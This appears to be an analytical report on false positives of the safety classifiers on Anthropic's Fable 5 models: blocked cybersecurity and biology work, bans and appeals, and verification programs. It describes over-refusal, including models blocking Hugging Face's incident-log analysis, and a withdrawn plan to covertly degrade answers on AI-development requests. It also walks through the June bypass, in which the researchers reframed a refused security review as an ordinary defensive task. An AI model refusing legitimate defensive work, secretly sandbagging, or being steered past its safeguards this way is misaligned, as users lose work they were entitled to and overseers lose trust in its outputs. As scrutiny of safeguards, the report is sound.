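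Early complaints came from these groups. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, saying that Fable rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable passed his routine incident-response and forensic tasks to Opus. A reporter had the same experience with basic questions about cancer, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026). These accounts show what kinds of error occurred but not how often, since people rarely write about requests that went through.

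*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* measured the false-positive rate using harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard academic test. It sampled questions across subjects, which can show where the errors are concentrated, and used Opus 4.8 as a control. It warns that Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model, so the measured rates apply only to the time of the test.

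*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate to Opus was 100%.

### A safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic originally planned another safeguard that would work without notifying users. If a request seemed to be about developing advanced language models, Fable would give a subtly worse answer. The company disclosed this on page 13 of the model's system card, and AI researchers quickly condemned it (Understanding AI, *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). Some accused the company of "secret sabotage", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Within two days of the launch, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the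 safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) welcomed the change but called for the company to drop the restriction altogether.

False positives are very hard to study when a system doesn't tell users it has flagged them. A user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether a classifier intervened or the model was bad at the task, so they have nothing definite to report. Outside testers can't count the flags, and the operator loses the complaints that would show where its classifier goes wrong.

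### The safety margin and the four classes of request

Many of these blocks were deliberate. They were part of a safety margin, which stops some harmless requests in order to catch dangerous ones that look slightly safer than they are. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a weak jailbreak may unlock only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

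In July, Anthropic explained how it sorts requests about cybersecurity:

| Class | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of them |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block them until Anthropic can limit access to known professionals |
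| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow them; any block is probably a false positive |

Every class includes legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as getting past antivirus software, but it blocks them because they help attackers far more. It says that legitimate high-risk requests differ from harmful ones in who is doing the work and with whose permission. A classifier usually can't determine that from the request.

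The boundary between high and low risk is also hard to apply. The risk class of a request to find a flaw depends on whether other models could find the same flaw. The classifier would have to judge how hard the flaw is to find before anyone has found it, and the right answer can change when a competitor releases a better model.

The list helps sort the complaints. Lee's incident-response work belongs to the benign class, so sending it to Opus was a mistake even by Anthropic's own rules. When Fable turns away a professional penetration tester, however, the policy is working as intended.

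### The June bypass

Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its classifiers. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on June 11 and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models. The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable and Mythos because of a "national security threat" that they did not explain, according to a company source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

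That evening, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. A report of one missed detection had therefore led to legitimate users losing access for nearly three weeks, which harmed them more than any of the classifiers' false positives.

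The dispute was over how serious the miss was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws as minor, relatively simple and already known. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. On Anthropic's severity scale, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets the lowest rating.

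Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused a direct request for a security review but did related work when the researchers asked for an ordinary defensive task. They then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris denies that this was a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. Fortune (2026) gives a slightly different account of her position, in which she accepts that the jailbreak was easy but argues that Fable's value to defenders outweighs the risk.

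Anthropic and Moussouris largely agree on what happened, but people could still judge it differently because Amazon's results seem to fall into three of the four classes. Fixing simple flaws is benign, finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk, and writing exploits is high-risk. Anthropic concluded that the technique "only involved routine defensive cybersecurity work", which is hard to reconcile with its rule against generating exploits automatically. Moussouris calls the scripts tests of the repairs. The same script could be both a test and an exploit, because checking that a repair works may require triggering the flaw.

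Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the bypass minor. Moussouris's view is more credible because she later criticised the company's remedy. The government's case is hard to assess because, according to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific details of the threat.

### What the remedy cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more.

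The 99% is a detection rate for one known technique, so, like results from a fixed set of disguised abuse, it doesn't show how well the classifier would catch an attacker who tries something else. If defenders also make the kind of requests used in the technique, a classifier that blocks 99% of such requests will block about 99% of the defenders who make them. For example, if 1,000 developers and one attacker send these requests each day, the classifier would block about 990 developers a day and, on most days, the attacker.

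It is also unclear how much the block hinders an attacker. Fable passes the request to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's tests showed that Opus could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Opus has separate safeguards, which might catch the request. The best argument for the new classifier is that someone might later apply the technique to harder code, where Fable's greater ability would matter. Anthropic says the report revealed no such use, but a test on simple, known flaws was unlikely to reveal any.

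Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the fix did so, because defenders do routine coding and debugging every day. Her evidence is mainly Anthropic's admission. She also mentions that a question about bee flatulence set off the biology filter, but one example doesn't show how often such errors happen.

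### The August rewrite for biology

Anthropic says it blocked almost all biology when it launched its model Fable because helpful and harmful research are often hard to tell apart. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and researchers isolated toxic parts of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Anthropic chose to release Fable with a crude classifier and refine it later rather than hold the model back until it had a more precise one.

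Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retraining the classifier cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a question goes to a weaker model, by about 85%. Before retraining it, staff rewrote its constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and produced new training data. Fable could then explain laboratory results and symptoms, help students and support doctors with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional research.

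It is much less clear whether the new classifier catches as much abuse as the old one. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no detection rate from before or after the change. Anthropic also says that the classifier became better at subtle distinctions and that the company moved the blocking boundary towards the harmful end. Moving the boundary could let more abuse through.

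The 85% reduction doesn't show whether the new classifier still catches harmful requests. Suppose the old classifier diverted 1,000 biology requests a day, ten of them harmful, and the new one diverts 150. The reduction would be 85% whether those 150 included all ten harmful requests or none. To show that detection held, Anthropic could run both classifiers on the same harmful requests and publish the two detection rates. It would also need to repeat its red teaming, because harmful requests can be disguised as any of the newly permitted uses.

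The 85% figure has also changed meaning since August. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* stated that the biology safeguards fire 85% less often for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower category than all biology-related fallbacks. If professional research had caused a third of the original fallbacks and remained blocked, total fallbacks could have fallen by at most two thirds. The August and September statements can both be true only if professional research that remained blocked caused a small share of the original fallbacks.

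### Fewer mistakes or looser rules

Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 as its leading public model on September 1 and introduced new cyber classifiers with it. People who program with Claude Code, the company's coding tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, though it is still not allowed to write exploits. Because Anthropic now allows some requests it previously meant to block, flags would have fallen even if the classifier had become no more accurate.

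Anthropic's announcement also describes the 60% as a reduction in false positives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model defines a false positive as a use that the classifier is not intended to block. It also says that the company chose a wider safety margin because the new model is more capable, and that the classifiers will still block some harmless uses out of caution. If the company intends those blocks, they may not count as false positives. An operator could then widen its margin, block more harmless requests and still report fewer false positives. Counting every legitimate request that the classifier blocks, whether or not the operator intended the block, would avoid this.

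The system card's summary reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak in Fable 5.1, but this covers only the most serious failures and doesn't establish what share of ordinary attacks the classifiers catch. The summary also says the classifiers are still more likely to fire than those on Opus 5. Anthropic's help page for the Fable models, which also covers the later Fable 5.2, still says users should expect high fallback rates on routine cybersecurity tasks.

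### Security staff blocked during an attack

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, discovered that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Its staff wanted to use language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and find out what the agent had done. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the commercial models they tried first blocked the work. The log contained real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying it out.

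The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models that blocked the work as Claude Opus and Fable. Log analysis and incident response are both on Anthropic's list of benign uses, so the blocks were false positives under Anthropic's own policy. They resemble the error in the case of the woman who quoted her ex's threat to report it. An attack log contains hostile commands, and a classifier that reacts to the commands alone will flag the victim. Fable's unusually wide safety margin can't fully explain the blocks, because Opus blocked the work too.

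Talos, Cisco's security research group, cites the Hugging Face incident as an example of the "safety penalty", its term for the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work. Talos does not report that its own analysts were blocked, so the two accounts describe one case. Talos also says the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response, but Hugging Face doesn't mention a delay and emphasises how fast the analysis was.

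Talos recommends that security teams record how often models refuse their requests. If a team knows that all its work is legitimate, its refusal rate is a false-positive rate for that kind of user, measured on real tasks. Few outside tests can provide such a measurement. Collecting these rates from many teams would show how concentrated the errors are among defenders, which an average over all sessions hides.

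Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Talos goes further and argues that organisations should control the safeguards on the models they use for defence.

### What a flagged user can do

Anthropic's apps label a rerouted answer with the name of the model that wrote it. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model. They can also report a mistaken block. Switching back to Fable in the same conversation may not help, because the conversation still contains the original request.

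A wrong flag can also cost the user money. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, to discourage large-scale probing of its safeguards. The charge applies to blocks for biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models, where the company says its false-positive rates are lowest. It does not apply to cybersecurity blocks at that stage. Charging only where false positives are least common is a sensible way to limit the harm, but Anthropic's help page doesn't give the rates.

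### Verified access and its costs

Anthropic's main answer to the wrongful flagging of professionals is to check who they are and then relax the classifiers for them. The Cyber Verification Program gives vetted security workers access to some Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions, and in September Anthropic said Mythos models would follow. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, offers Mythos 5.1 to biologists. When Anthropic announced the model, only the program's first participants had joined, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations.

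Verifying some users can make things worse for honest users who remain unverified. Suppose 1,000 honest professionals and one attacker ask for the same kind of help, so about 0.1% of those asking are malicious. If 900 of the professionals get verified, the operator can safely serve them, but the malicious share of the 101 people left rises to about 1%. An operator that weighs the harm of helping an attacker against the harm of refusing an honest user should therefore become stricter with the unverified group, including the 100 honest professionals whose behaviour hasn't changed.

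Some of those people will have good reasons for not applying. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an angry blog post by an engineer who asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product he was working on. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer complains that verification takes several working days, requires an identity document, ends any exemption from data retention, and may still end in a refusal. He instead used GLM 5.3 to confirm and fix the flaw.

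The post is one person's account, with no transcript to check. But Anthropic lists fixing a simple flaw as a benign use, and the engineer was writing in November, more than two months after the company announced fewer interventions. Verification also takes several days, so it can't help a team that is already under attack unless the team applied beforehand. Moussouris expects most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos.

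Conflict over data retention is hard to avoid, because someone has to read flagged exchanges to learn which flags were wrong. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it adopted a policy of keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives. Business customers objected, and in September the company announced a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account. By default, the customer's staff will do any human review, so they would see mistaken flags before Anthropic did. The classifier would improve only if they passed that information on.

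### Bans and appeals

A ban is a much harsher penalty than a fallback, but the figures on bans measure error less directly than they first appear to. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives totals for the first half of 2026, and the table compares them with the totals Anthropic published for the previous six months.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
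| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The 10.6% and 0.4% figures are not false-positive rates, because they don't count the legitimate accounts that Anthropic left alone. They are closer to measures of precision, though poor ones.

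Many bans may have nothing to do with an abuse classifier. Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from a country it does not serve. Campaigns to copy a model can involve thousands of fake accounts, so a few operations may account for a large number of bans. The page does not separate bans by these grounds, although it does separate reports of child sexual abuse material by source, with 2,018 from a classifier and 12,614 from matching files against known images. A similar breakdown for bans would make the figures far more useful.

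The other reason is that about 96% of bans drew no appeal. Someone who runs 500 fake accounts will probably open new ones instead of appealing. An innocent person who depends on Claude for work has a strong reason to appeal, but one who rarely used the account may not bother. Reviewers also make mistakes, so a rejected appeal doesn't prove that the ban was right.

Two very different situations would produce the same published number of reversals:

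| | Few wrong bans | Many wrong bans |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate accounts banned | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share of their owners who appeal | 50% | 8% |
| Share of those appeals that succeed | 84% | 52.5% |
| Bans reversed | 42,000 | 42,000 |
| Wrong bans as a share of all bans | 0.9% | 8.8% |

If Anthropic had 100 million legitimate accounts, the false-positive rate would be 0.1% in the first case and 1% in the second. If each reversal corrected a real mistake, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts, but the number of reversals doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

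Between the two periods, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold but reversals rose almost 25-fold, so an appeal became about three times as likely to succeed. The reason is unclear. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have reviewed appeals more carefully or enforced a rule that was easier to misapply, such as one about location. Some of the 2026 reversals could also be of bans made in 2025.

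Anthropic could estimate how many bans are wrong by asking reviewers to examine a random sample of banned accounts, including those whose owners never appealed, without telling them the outcome of any appeal. This would still miss the milder penalties. For example, a student whose harmless biology question was sent to Opus has no ban to appeal and isn't counted in these figures.

### Error rates under EU law

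The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. These could in principle supply the figures that voluntary reports leave out. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025. According to its overview, the company detects violations with Claude models prompted or specially trained as classifiers, but the overview contains no error rates. Anthropic puts its statistics in separate templates, which cover only the Claude.ai features that fall under the act, and says the format does not always suit this kind of service.

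A published error rate under the act would still need a clear definition. If a company counts an automated decision as an error only when a user complains and wins, the rate, like the appeal figures, misses errors that nobody successfully contests. Having people recheck a random sample of all automated decisions, including decisions to leave content alone, would avoid this.
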